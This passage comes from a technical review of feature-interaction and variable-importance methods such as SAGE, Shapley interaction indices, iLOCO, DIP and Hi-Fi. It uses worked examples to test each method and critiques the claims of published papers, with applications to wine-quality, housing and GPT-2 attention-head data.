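| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
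|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| SAGE | 7 | 6 | 5 | | | | |
| Second-order Shapley, Faith-Shap | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | |
| Shapley-Taylor | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | |

Every row sums to 18, but the rows differ in how well their scores predict the performance of a smaller model. The forecast for a subset of features is the sum of the scores of all the features and pairs inside it. The next table lists the forecast minus the actual value.

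| Subset | Actual $v(S)$ | SAGE | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | +3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | +5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | +5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 5 | +8 | +1.5 | +3 |
| {1,3} | 4 | +8 | +1.5 | +3 |
| {2,3} | 5 | +6 | +1.5 | +3 |

Pair scores make the forecasts much better, even though neither method can represent the term that contains half of the predictive power. Faith-Shap spreads the remaining error evenly over the subsets but gives negative scores to single features. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but overestimates every pair by 3 units. Shapley-Taylor is better for reading single-feature scores directly, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting how a range of smaller models would perform.

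### Where the larger interactions go

If no interaction involves more than two features, all of these scores equal the Möbius coefficients and there is nothing to choose between them. Larger interactions do not disappear when a method stops at pairs. The method moves them into the scores it does report, and each index does so differently. The table shows what each pair and each single feature receives from an interaction worth 1 unit:

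| Index, cut off at pairs | Three-way: each pair | Three-way: each feature | Four-way: each pair | Four-way: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order Shapley | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

A high score for a pair is therefore not evidence of a pairwise term. In the worked example, the scores of $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ come entirely from the three-way interaction. A negative score for a single feature can be a useful warning of interactions above the cut-off. With independent features, an optimal model and squared error, it can only come from such an interaction, because every Möbius coefficient is a variance.

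Raising the cut-off gradually solves the problem. Fumagalli and colleagues describe these methods as a sequence that runs from the Shapley value, where the cut-off is one feature, to the Möbius coefficients, where it is all $d$ features. The number of scores grows quickly as the cut-off rises. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million subsets.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* criticizes pair scores using the example of three-way XOR, where the target is 1 if an odd number of three fair bits are 1. The paper proves that the Shapley interaction index gives each pair $+1/4$ or $-1/4$, and states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero. The claim about Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap is true only if the cut-off is three or higher. With a cut-off at pairs, the scores still have to add up to the total, so the pairs cannot all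 be zero.

The theorem also applies these indices to individual predictions, so the sign varies between inputs. For $v$ under squared error, the three-way coefficient is 1/4. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/8, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/12. Both values are positive for every pair, but the paper's main criticism still holds because neither value shows that the interaction needs all three bits.

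### Largest values instead of averages

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* suggests recording the extremes of the discrete derivative over all sets $T$. The synergy of a pair is the largest positive value, and the redundancy is the size of the most negative value. In the worked example, the synergies would be 13 for $\{2,3\}$ and 9 for the other pairs, with no redundancy. Keeping the two numbers separate shows when two features help each other in one context and replace each other in another, which an average can hide.

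The paper applies this to ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2. Attention heads are components that move information between words. The task is to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two, and the payoff is how strongly the model favors that name over the other. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so the experiment covers all of them.

Previous research had labelled the heads by their apparent function. Pairs with one "induction" head and one "S-inhibition" head had an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. The induction head and a "duplicate-token" head had no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226, which suggests that one can replace the other. Three pairs of "name-mover" heads had an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165, which would partly cancel in a signed average.

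Each pair of heads has 256 possible contexts, and the maximum over 256 noisy estimates tends to be too extreme. The maximum also describes a single context, which may not matter in practice.

### Interaction LOCO

Little, Zheng and Allen take a more direct approach in *iLOCO*. Their score for a pair is

$$\text{iLOCO}_{ij} = \text{LOCO}_i + \text{LOCO}_j - \text{LOCO}_{ij},$$

where $\text{LOCO}_{ij}$ is the rise in loss when the analyst refits the model without either feature. In the worked example, removing $X_1$ costs 13 units, removing $X_2$ costs 14 and removing both costs 18, so the pair scores $13 + 14 - 18 = 9$. The pair $\{1,3\}$ also scores 9, and $\{2,3\}$ scores 13.

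These are the numbers in the right-hand column of the first table, because iLOCO is the discrete derivative of a pair when all the other features are present. It does for pairs what LOCO does for single features, and it counts every interaction that involves both members in full:

$$\text{iLOCO}_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} m(T).$$

When the features are independent, the model is optimal and the loss is squared error, this equals the superset measure, which Giles Hooker had proposed for functional decompositions. The superset measure is the total variance of all the terms that contain both features.

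*iLOCO* makes the stronger claim that the score isolates the pairwise term of the functional decomposition. The worked example contradicts this, since $\{1,2\}$ has no pairwise term but scores 9. The discrepancy arises because the proof removes a feature from the model by subtracting its main effect and pairwise terms, but not its three-way and higher terms. The claim is correct for models with no interactions beyond pairs.

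The score extends to larger groups by alternating sums. For the three features in the worked example, the losses from removing each feature alone add up to 40, the losses from removing each pair add up to 49, and the loss from removing all three is 18. The three-way score is therefore $40 - 49 + 18 = 9$. This is the true three-way coefficient, because no larger set contains these features.

However, the general definition in the February 2025 version of *iLOCO* has a sign error. It multiplies the loss from removing a subset $T$ of the group $S$ by $(-1)^{|S|-|T|}$. For triples, this matches the calculation above. For pairs, it gives $\text{LOCO}_{ij} - \text{LOCO}_i - \text{LOCO}_j$, the negative of the paper's own pairwise score, and the sign is also reversed for every other group with an even number of features. Using $(-1)^{|T|+1}$ makes the definition consistent. *Transactions on Machine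 Learning Research* published the paper in 2026, and anyone implementing the higher-order score may want to check the sign in the version they use.

### Refitting, small ensembles and confidence intervals

The simplest way to compute iLOCO is to split the data in half, train the models on one half and measure their losses on the other. Scoring every pair requires training the full model, one model without each feature and one without each pair. That comes to 56 models for 10 features and 125,251 for 500.

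The paper's faster method, iLOCO-MP, trains thousands of small models, each on a random sample of the rows and a random sample of the features. The ensemble predicts by averaging them. To predict without features $i$ and $j$, the analyst averages only the small models trained without either. Scoring a pair therefore requires no further training, but the scores describe this ensemble, not another model the analyst may already have.

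Both methods produce a score for each row, so the analyst can calculate a confidence interval from the scores' mean and standard deviation. With a split, the interval applies to the models trained on one half of the data. With the ensemble, every row can be used for both training and testing, because the prediction for a row uses only small models that were not trained on it.

Little, Zheng and Allen prove that both intervals reach the intended coverage as the data set grows. For the ensemble, the proof requires the loss to change at no more than a fixed rate as the prediction changes. Absolute error meets this condition, but squared error does so only if the outcomes and predictions are bounded. The proof also requires the number of rows per small model to grow more slowly than the square root of the total number of rows. The simulations use a fixed 20 per cent of the rows, which grows faster,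 so the theorem does not cover them. Over 50 repetitions, the 90 per cent intervals for a pair without an interaction still contained the target slightly more often than intended.

### What the iLOCO simulations show

The main simulations have 10 independent, normally distributed features and 500 rows, with 20 replicates of each setting. Five features have main effects. The first scenario adds a product of $X_1$ and $X_2$, the second adds further pairwise products, and the third replaces them with a product of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. A method succeeds if it ranks $\{1,2\}$ first among the 45 pairs.

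The comparison includes Faith-Shap, iterative forest (a method specific to random forests), and Friedman's H-statistic, which measures how much of two features' joint effect on the predictions is not additive. In the first two scenarios, the two iLOCO methods had the highest success rates, which rose as the interaction got stronger. This is good evidence that they can find a pairwise interaction among main effects.

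The results for the third scenario are harder to interpret. *iLOCO* treats $\{1,2\}$ as a pair without signal, so a good method should rarely rank it first. The ensemble version almost never ranked it first, while the data-splitting version and Faith-Shap did so about a quarter of the time. The paper attributes these higher rates to instability and poor calibration. But a three-way product adds equally to the scores of $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so a method that detects it should rank each pair first in about a third of the replicates, which is close to the observed quarter given that there were only 20 replicates.

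The ensemble appeared to succeed because it could not learn the three-way interaction that the scenario was designed to test. Each small model used two of the ten features (20 per cent), so an average of these models can contain main effects and pairwise terms but no three-way term, however many models there are.

Small ensembles can also produce nonzero interaction scores where there are no interactions. Suppose that the outcome is $2X_1 + 2X_2 + 2X_3 + 2X_4 + 2X_5$, that five other features are irrelevant, that all ten are independent with variance 1, and that every two-feature model recovers the true effects of its features. Each feature is in a fifth of the models, so the ensemble shrinks each main effect to a fifth of its true size. Leaving out one feature raises this share to 2/9 for the others, and leaving out two raises it to 1/4. Under squared error, two relevant features then have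 an iLOCO score of $-0.19$, and two irrelevant features have a score of $+0.15$. Both scores are small next to the outcome's variance of 20.

A further test of the three-way score, using 50,000 small models in the third scenario, detected the triple in nearly 90 per cent of replicates when the interaction was strong. *iLOCO* does not mention giving each model more features for this test. If each model again had two features, the detections cannot reflect a three-way interaction learned by the ensemble. The same doubt applies to a test that still detected the pair $\{1,2\}$ when each small model had 10 per cent of the features, which would be only one feature out of ten.

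The runtimes, in seconds, are the clearest advantage:

| Size of the data set | iLOCO, ensemble | iLOCO, data splitting | Iterative forest | Faith-Shap | H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 rows, 10 features | 24.3 | 16.8 | 14.1 | 70.2 | 285.4 |
| 500 rows, 20 features | 27.2 | 144.7 | 17.8 | 72,801.3 | 97,201.2 |
| 1,000 rows, 100 features | 38.7 | 738.3 | 20.3 | over 6 days | over 6 days |
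| 10,000 rows, 500 features | 193.5 | 5,481.2 | 76.8 | over 6 days | over 6 days |

The iLOCO methods ran on 11 processes at once and the others did not, but parallel computing accounts for at most an 11-fold difference in running time. With 20 features, Faith-Shap took about 20 hours and the iLOCO ensemble took 27 seconds, which is far more than an 11-fold difference.

Little, Zheng and Allen also applied the ensemble version to real data. Among 15,972 rated cocktail recipes, the strongest interactions included triple sec with agave syrup and coffee liqueur with espresso. In a data set of car evaluations, one of the strongest was between "4 doors" and "5+ doors". No car has both, so that score depends on how the analyst coded the number of doors rather than on two properties that work well together.

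### Interactions in the orders that SAGE samples

SAGE adds features in random order, which produces information about pairs that the final average discards. In the worked example, $X_3$ adds 4 or 13 units when it comes after $X_2$ and nothing when it comes before. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) proposes a score based on this dependence.

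Their method plots every order as a point whose coordinates are the credits of two features, $i$ and $j$. Orders in which $i$ joins first form one cloud of points, and orders in which $j$ joins first form another. If the features work only together, the second to join receives the credit, so each cloud lies along an axis and the two form an L. If the features are redundant, the first to join receives the credit and the clouds swap places. The L-score measures the pattern:

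$$L = \frac{s_1 s_2 (h_1 - h_2)}{2}.$$

In the first cloud, feature $i$ joins first, and its credit is on the horizontal axis. For each cloud, $s$ is close to 1 if the points form a narrow line. The value of $h$ is 1 for a horizontal line and $-1$ for a vertical one. The score ranges from $-1$ for synergy to $+1$ for redundancy, with zero for independence.

For $\{2,3\}$ in the worked example, the points are (1, 13), (1, 13) and (1, 4) when $X_2$ joins first, and (14, 0), (14, 0) and (5, 0) when $X_3$ joins first. The first three points lie on a vertical line and the last three on a horizontal line, so the score is exactly $-1$. The other two pairs score about $-0.83$ and also have no pairwise term.

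Shamail and McWhite report a similar result for $Y = X_1X_2X_3$, where every pair scored about $-0.7$. They consider this a strength because, they argue, a consistent pattern across the pairs reveals a three-way interaction without a separate three-way score. But other structures can produce the same pattern, and it can miss pairwise interactions altogether.

Consider $Y = X_1X_2 + X_1X_3 + X_2X_3$, with independent features that are $+1$ or $-1$. Every pair interacts, and every discrete derivative is 1. The first feature to join adds nothing, the second adds 1 unit and the third adds 2. When $X_1$ joins before $X_2$, the points are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), which spread out along a diagonal. The cloud for the orders in which $X_2$ joins first also spreads out along a diagonal. With standard principal component analysis, which centres each cloud before finding its direction, both values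 of $h$ are zero. The L-score is therefore also zero, which under this method means that the features are independent.

The score uses the shape of each cloud but ignores its position. If the only interaction in the outcome is a product of two features, each cloud is a single point when the payoffs are exact. A single point has no direction, so any measured direction comes from noise. The average positions would be more informative. In the example with three products, $X_2$'s average payoff is $5/3$ when it joins after $X_1$ and $1/3$ when it joins before, which correctly indicates synergy.

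The published evidence comes from simulations. In one test, the outcome is $X_1^3X_2$ plus noise, and the L-score is strongly negative, as it should be. Shamail and McWhite describe $X_1$ as the dominant feature because its average credit is slightly higher. But if the two features are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero, neither predicts the outcome alone, and both get equal credit under an exact model. Any difference in credit would then come from the fitted model or the sample rather than the cube.

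### Splitting a single prediction

*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) scores changes in individual predictions instead of performance. It defines a feature's "main effect" as the average change in a prediction when the feature's value is replaced with random ones. The interaction of two features is the change from replacing both, minus the two main effects.

The stated formulas do not separate main effects from interactions. For $Y = X_1X_2$, with independent features of mean zero, each feature's "main effect" is the whole product $x_1x_2$ and the interaction is $-x_1x_2$. For XOR, both scores have a size of 1/2 at every input. These formulas therefore cannot produce the results Oh reports for an XOR simulation, where main effects are below 0.01 and the interaction dominates. Until the published definition and the experiments match, the results are not a sound reason to use the method.

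### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Any of these scores can also change if the analyst chooses a different model that predicts just as well. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* warns that a well-trained model may not preserve the true interactions, and that models with similar accuracy can differ in how strongly their features interact. It recommends examining interaction scores across a class of models with nearly equal accuracy.

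The worked example shows how this affects performance scores. Suppose one model learns the three-way term at half its true size, another learns the main effect of $X_1$ at a quarter of its true size, and each learns everything else correctly. Each loses 2.25 units of predictive power, leaving 15.75. The three-way interaction contributes 6.75 units in the first model and 9 in the second, but comparing the models' overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

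## Correlated features: separating interaction from shared information

Under squared error, with independent features and an optimal model, the Möbius coefficient of a pair of features is the variance of their interaction. When features are correlated, the coefficient also depends on how much information they share. It can then be positive even if the features don't interact, and zero or negative even if they do.

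Correlation can make a pair's coefficient nonzero even when the function is a plain sum with no interaction. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Each feature alone also predicts part of the other, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = (1+\rho)^2$, while $v(\{1,2\}) = 2 + 2\rho$. The coefficient of the pair is therefore $-2\rho(1+\rho)$. It is $-1.5$ when $\rho = 0.5$ and $+0.5$ when $\rho = -0.5$. In the second case, that is half of the total predictive power.

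### Different outcomes with identical payoffs

König and colleagues show that interaction and correlation can cancel exactly. They add a product to the sum,

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + c\,X_1X_2,$$

and compare two cases. In one, $c = 0$ and the features are uncorrelated, so the features neither interact nor share information. In the other, $c = \sqrt{6}$ and the correlation is 0.5. As shares of the outcome's variance, the payoffs are the same in both cases: 0.5 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair.

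When the outcome includes the product, its variance is 10.5 and each feature alone explains 5.25. Of that 5.25, 2.25 comes from the sum and 3 from the product. A single feature can predict part of the product because the two features are positively correlated. Given $X_1$, the best guess for $X_1X_2$ is $0.5X_1^2$.

Any score that depends only on these payoffs must be the same in both cases. SAGE and LOCO both give each feature half of the predictive power. The Möbius coefficient, the Shapley interaction index and iLOCO are all zero for the pair. More data would not distinguish the two cases, because their true payoffs are the same.

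The payoffs and the correlation together still don't determine the size of the pure interaction. König and colleagues give three outcomes that depend on the same two normal features, which have a correlation of 0.5. The payoffs are about 0.7, 0.3 and 1 for all three outcomes, but the pure interaction, calculated from the coefficients in the paper, accounts for 0, 10 and 27 per cent of the variance.

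### How DIP isolates the interaction

The missing information is in the prediction function. König and colleagues recover it with a method called DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies"). It compares two groups of features, $J$ and its complement $\bar J$. For example, $J$ might be one feature and $\bar J$ all the others.

The analyst first fits the best unrestricted predictor $f$, then the best predictor of the form $g = g_J(x_J) + g_{\bar J}(x_{\bar J})$. This second model may contain interactions within each group but none between the groups. The residual $h = f - g$ is the pure interaction between the two groups.

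The residual $h$ has mean zero given the features in $J$, and also given those in $\bar J$. If either group could predict any part of $h$, adding that part to $g$ would improve the fit, so $g$ would not be the best additive model. The pure interaction therefore contributes nothing to $v(J)$ or $v(\bar J)$, and it is uncorrelated with both parts of $g$.

The joint performance follows from expanding the variances. With both groups known,

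$$v(D) = \operatorname{Var}(g_J) + \operatorname{Var}(g_{\bar J}) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(g_J, g_{\bar J}) + \operatorname{Var}(h).$$

With only $J$ known, the best prediction is $g_J$ plus whatever $X_J$ reveals about $g_{\bar J}$, so

$$v(J) = \operatorname{Var}(g_J) + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_{\bar J} \mid X_J]) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(g_J, g_{\bar J}),$$

and likewise for $\bar J$. Subtracting both standalone payoffs from the joint one gives

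$$v(D) = v(J) + v(\bar J) + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(h)}_{\text{interaction surplus}} - \operatorname{Dep}(J, \bar J),$$

$$\operatorname{Dep}(J, \bar J) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_J \mid X_{\bar J}]) + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_{\bar J} \mid X_J])}_{\text{cross-predictability}} + \underbrace{2\operatorname{Cov}(g_J, g_{\bar J})}_{\text{covariance}}.$$

Cross-predictability is the part of the variance in each group's effect that the other group could also explain. It is never negative, so it can only reduce joint performance relative to the sum of the standalone payoffs. The covariance can have either sign, and a negative covariance raises joint performance.

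Applied to the two cases above, the decomposition gives these contributions, again as shares of the variance:

| Contribution | $c = 0$, correlation 0 | $c = \sqrt6$, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction surplus | 0 | +0.26 |
| Cross-predictability | 0 | −0.07 |
| Covariance | 0 | −0.19 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

The surplus is only 0.26, even though the term $\sqrt6\,X_1X_2$ has a variance of 7.5 out of a total of 10.5. The pure interaction has a variance of only 2.7. When the features are positively correlated, their product resembles a sum of squares, which the additive model can represent. Its best fit contains about $0.98X_1^2 + 0.98X_2^2$, although the formula for $Y$ has no squares. The share of a function's variance that is due to interaction therefore depends on the joint distribution of the features.

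In practice, the interaction surplus is the test error of $g$ minus that of $f$. The dependence term can then be calculated from the payoffs by subtraction. Besides the full model, the method requires fitting $g$ and a separate model for each of the two groups. The surplus will not include any interaction that $f$ fails to learn, and it will be too large if $g$ is badly fitted.

König and colleagues prove that the parts of $g$ are unique, up to a constant, under mild conditions. One sufficient condition is that the features have a strictly positive density and the component functions are continuous. Duplicate columns violate this condition. If $X_1 = X_2 = Y$, any split $g = aX_1 + (1-a)X_2$ predicts $Y$ perfectly. Changing $a$ shifts credit between cross-predictability and covariance but doesn't change their total, the dependence term, which can therefore be interpreted even when its two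 parts cannot.

Strongly correlated features can also have a dependence term of zero. Suppose two features are two-digit numbers that share their first digit but have independent last digits, and the target is the sum of the last digits. The numbers are highly correlated, but the shared digit is irrelevant to the target, so the two features share no information about it.

### Homework, study hours and review sessions

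Three small examples by König and colleagues show what the terms mean. A student's exam points depend on two binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

In the first example, the features are whether a student did the homework and whether they studied for at least ten hours, and each adds 4 points. Homework takes time, so the two features have the same value for 75 per cent of students. In the second example, doing the homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2. Students who did the homework tend to skip the session, so the features have the same value for only 25 per cent of students. The third example uses homework and study hours again, but a student gets 8 points for doing either one and nothing extra for doing both.

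| Outcome | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Interaction surplus | Cross-predictability | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework and study hours add up | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Homework and review session add up | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.25 | +2 |
| Either homework or study hours is enough | 9 | 9 | 15 | +3 | −2 | −4 |

Attending the review session has no predictive power on its own, even though it raises every student's score by 2 points. Students who attend are less likely to have done the homework, and the two effects cancel, so the average score is 3 points with or without attendance. Once the model includes homework as a feature, attendance becomes informative. Statisticians call this suppression or enhancement, and it occurs in ordinary linear regression.

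The Möbius coefficients of the pairs are $-6$, $+0.75$ and $-3$. Only the third outcome has an interaction, and its coefficient is negative. The second outcome is a plain sum, but its coefficient is positive. An analyst who took a positive sign as evidence of an interaction and a negative sign as evidence against one would be wrong about the second and third outcomes.

### Splitting a SAGE value into three parts

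A SAGE value averages the gains from adding feature $j$ to different sets $S$. DIP applies to each of these gains, with $j$ as one group and $S$ as the other. Let $p_S$ be the probability that exactly the features in $S$ join before $j$ in a random order. Then

$$\phi_j = v(\{j\}) + \sum_{S} p_S \operatorname{Int}(j, S) - \sum_{S} p_S \operatorname{Dep}(j, S),$$

where $\operatorname{Int}(j,S)$ is the interaction surplus between $j$ and $S$. The three parts are what the feature predicts alone, its average gain from interactions and its average loss (or gain) from dependence.

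In the third student example, each feature has a SAGE value of 7.5, which splits into $9 + 1.5 - 3$. For normal features with $c = \sqrt6$, each normalised value of 0.5 splits into $0.5 + 0.13 - 0.13$. When features are independent, the dependence part is zero, and the interaction part is the feature's equal share of each interaction. In the worked example from the opening section, the SAGE values of 7, 6 and 5 split into $4+3$, $1+5$ and $0+5$.

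This answers one of the main complaints about SAGE, that a reader cannot see how much of a score comes from interactions. But it is slow to compute, because every set $S$ in the average needs its own additive model. König and colleagues sampled 100 orders for each of two data sets with about ten features, which took about an hour and a half per data set on a laptop. The same split of the LOCO scores took about ten minutes.

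The result still does not show which features interact with each other. To find out, the analyst has to run DIP on pairs of features, but a pair's surplus can change when other features enter the model. An interaction between two features may reflect the effect of a third feature that the pairwise model omits.

### Hi-Fi and the search for companion features

*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2025) extends LOCO into Hi-Fi ("High-order Interactions for Feature Importance"), whose strength is that it identifies a feature's partners. LOCO measures what a feature adds to all the others, whereas Hi-Fi measures what it adds to a set $z$ of other features and searches for the sets where this gain $L_z$ is smallest and largest. From these gains it computes the same unique, redundant and synergistic parts as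 *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*: $U = L_{\min}$, $R = L_\varnothing - L_{\min}$ and $S = L_{\max} - L_\varnothing$, where $L_\varnothing$ is the gain from the feature alone. The parts add up to $L_{\max}$, the feature's largest possible contribution, which usually differs from its LOCO score.

With many features the analyst cannot try every set, so Hi-Fi adds companions one at a time, choosing the one that changes the gain most. It stops when the change is no larger than a randomly shuffled copy of the companion could produce. On the paper's data sets, which have at most ten features, an exhaustive search gave the same results. The companions in the two final sets show which features replace the feature being studied and which make it more useful.

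In a simulation, synergy arises both from correlation between features and from an interaction. The target is $a_1 + b_1 + c + d_1d_2$ plus a little noise. The model is given $c$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, but only two stand-ins each for $a_1$ and $b_1$. The stand-ins for $a_1$ have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with it and $-0.5$ with each other. Alone they explain 25 and 9 per cent of its variance, but together they explain 65 per cent, so Hi-Fi reports synergy. It also reports synergy for $d_1$ and $d_2$, which are independent but enter the target as a product. The stand-ins for $b_1$ have the same correlations with it but a correlation of $+0.5$ with each other. Together they explain only 25 per cent of its variance, so Hi-Fi reports redundancy.

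Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues explain that their synergy includes gains from both interaction and correlation, whereas DIP separates interaction but puts the helpful and harmful effects of correlation into one dependence term. They describe the methods as complementary.

There is a more serious limitation, which follows from the formulas: Hi-Fi uses nothing except the payoffs. It is therefore subject to the indistinguishability result, and can miss an interaction altogether. These are its scores for $X_1$ in the examples above:

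| Outcome | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | DIP's interaction surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework and study hours add up | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Homework and review session add up | 2.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Either homework or study hours is enough | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Normal features, $c = \sqrt6$ (shares of variance) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

For both outcomes with an interaction, Hi-Fi finds no synergy. The correlation fully offsets the interaction in the last row and more than offsets it in the row above. The scores still correctly describe predictive value, but they are not evidence about the form of the function. An analyst choosing which features to measure together may not care where a gain comes from.

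*Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues, 2025) applies Hi-Fi to deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 107 Italian provinces over five years, with 32 features. Ozone, PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) and nitrogen dioxide had the highest synergy scores, and the density of urban green areas had notable synergy with these pollutants. The paper suggests that green areas may modulate the effects of pollution. But the model is a linear regression, in which a pollutant has the same effect however much green space a province has. The synergy can only come from correlated features, as in the review-session example, so the analysis gives no evidence of modulation.

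The same group's particle-physics example, which distinguishes protons from pions in about 4.75 million simulated particles, has a better-founded interpretation. Momentum has little unique value but strong synergy with velocity, because the two together determine a particle's mass. Even here, a product term seems largely unnecessary, since linear regression gave similar results to a model with products.

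### Wine quality

Both groups also analysed the same data on about 6,500 wines, predicting a quality score from ten chemical measurements. König and colleagues used explainable boosting machines, additive models whose interaction terms an analyst can switch on and off. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues used linear regression.

Density and residual sugar have the highest LOCO scores. DIP shows that sugar predicts little by itself and that its score comes from its relationship with other features, mainly through a positive contribution from dependence. Sugar has almost no correlation with quality ($-0.03$), while density has a correlation of $-0.30$. Sugar also makes wine denser (their correlation is 0.55). Among wines of similar density, sugar has an average correlation of $+0.17$ with quality. Sweeter wines therefore tend to be rated higher at a given density, but they also tend to be denser,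 and denser wines tend to be rated lower, which is why sugar's overall correlation with quality is close to zero.

Hi-Fi independently ranks the same pair, density and residual sugar, as the most synergistic features. Since the model is linear, this synergy must come from correlation and does not indicate a product term. DIP's dependence term is consistent with this.

DIP and Hi-Fi agree less about citric acid. In DIP it is one of the best standalone predictors, but its LOCO score is close to zero because it shares its information with volatile acidity, density and chlorides. Hi-Fi lists those three features as the most redundant, but not citric acid. The choice of model may explain the difference. A linear regression captures only the straight-line part of a feature's relation to quality, so it may have missed the information that citric acid shares.

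A single Shapley-based score does not show how much of a feature's contribution is unique, redundant or synergistic. In the follow-up by Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues, density, volatile acidity and residual sugar have the highest Shapley effects. Density ranks near the top for all three kinds of contribution, whereas sugar stands out mainly for synergy. A Shapley effect is a weighted average of the gains $L_z$, so it always lies between $U$ and $U + R + S$, but its position in that range does not show which part is large.

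### Latitude and longitude in California

Two analyses of the California housing data appear to contradict each other. König and colleagues find that longitude and latitude have little predictive power on their own but the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of interactions. The two features' SAGE values also come largely from interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues find strong individual effects for both features and a negative pairwise effect, which they interpret as redundancy.

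The two analyses differ in three ways. König and colleagues explain performance, while Fumagalli and colleagues explain the variance of a boosted-tree model's output. König and colleagues refit models, which under squared error amounts to conditional removal, while Fumagalli and colleagues use marginal removal. Finally, their scores include different terms. The negative effect is the Möbius coefficient of the pair with no other features present, while DIP's surplus for longitude includes all interactions of any order between longitude and the other features.

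Changing the game and the removal method is enough to reverse the coefficient's sign. For example, the additive model $-X_1 - X_2$ has no interaction. Suppose its features each have variance 1 and their correlation is $-0.9$. Marginal removal breaks the correlation, so each feature alone gives an output variance of 1. Together they give 0.2, because their effects mostly cancel in the actual data, and the coefficient is $0.2 - 1 - 1 = -1.8$. Now suppose the outcome equals the model's output, and measure predictive power under conditional removal. Each feature alone has a predictive power of 0.01 and both together have 0.2. The coefficient is $+0.18$, because the features are more useful together than the sum of their separate contributions.

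Something similar may well happen with the housing data. California runs from north-west to south-east, so districts farther north also tend to lie farther west. If predicted prices fall both towards the north and away from the coast, fixing one coordinate and drawing the other from the whole state would produce large individual effects. These effects would partly cancel in the real data, making the pairwise coefficient negative and leaving each coordinate a poor predictor by itself. A negative coefficient in this game can therefore mean that two effects oppose each other, which is almost the opposite of redundancy. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that correlation adds covariances between terms to the coefficients of the sensitivity game.

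Their model also has the strong interactions between the coordinates and median income described earlier. These would contribute to DIP's surplus for longitude, so that surplus does not come entirely from pinpointing a location. Applying DIP to latitude and longitude alone, as König and colleagues did for pairs of wine features, would show how much of the interaction is between the two coordinates.

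### Marginal and conditional SAGE

SAGE's definition uses conditional removal, but its usual algorithm uses marginal removal. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* treats these as two different estimands, or quantities to be estimated. Using more data to estimate one does not produce an estimate of the other.

The paper's main example has two normal features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome with variance 1 that depends only on the first. The second feature has a standalone payoff of 0.36 because it partly predicts the first, but it adds nothing once the first is known. Its conditional SAGE value is the average of 0.36 and 0, which is 0.18, leaving 0.82 for the first feature. Marginal SAGE gives 1 and 0 because changing the second feature never changes the model's output.

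*A Principled Approach* argues that this disqualifies conditional SAGE for scientific discovery. The paper proposes a minimal requirement that a score be zero exactly when a feature adds no information about the target beyond the other features. It points out that Covert and colleagues themselves describe important features as those whose absence harms performance, and deleting the second feature here would not harm performance.

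The objection is right about deletion, but 0.18 is not an error, because a researcher who could measure only the second feature would explain 36 per cent of the variance. DIP makes the score easier to read by splitting it into a standalone part of 0.36 and a dependence part of $-0.18$, with no interaction. Whether to credit the feature depends on whether the other feature will always be available.

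The paper's evidence from real data is similarly ambiguous. In a bicycle rental data set, conditional SAGE and single-feature scores gave importance to the year, while the measures that meet the requirement gave it none. The paper concludes that the year is irrelevant. However, the version of these data that Ewald and colleagues used also includes the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If the paper's version included that feature too, a score of zero shows only that the year is replaceable.

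Marginal SAGE does not fully meet the requirement either, although the paper states a proposition that it does. It gives zero to a feature that an optimal model does not use, but it can also give zero to one that the model relies on. Let $Y = X_1 - 0.5X_2$, where the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Under marginal removal, $X_2$ alone makes predictions worse than a constant guess, with a payoff of $-0.25$. Added to $X_1$, it contributes $+0.25$. Its marginal SAGE value is therefore zero, even though refitting without it would reduce the model's predictive power by a quarter.

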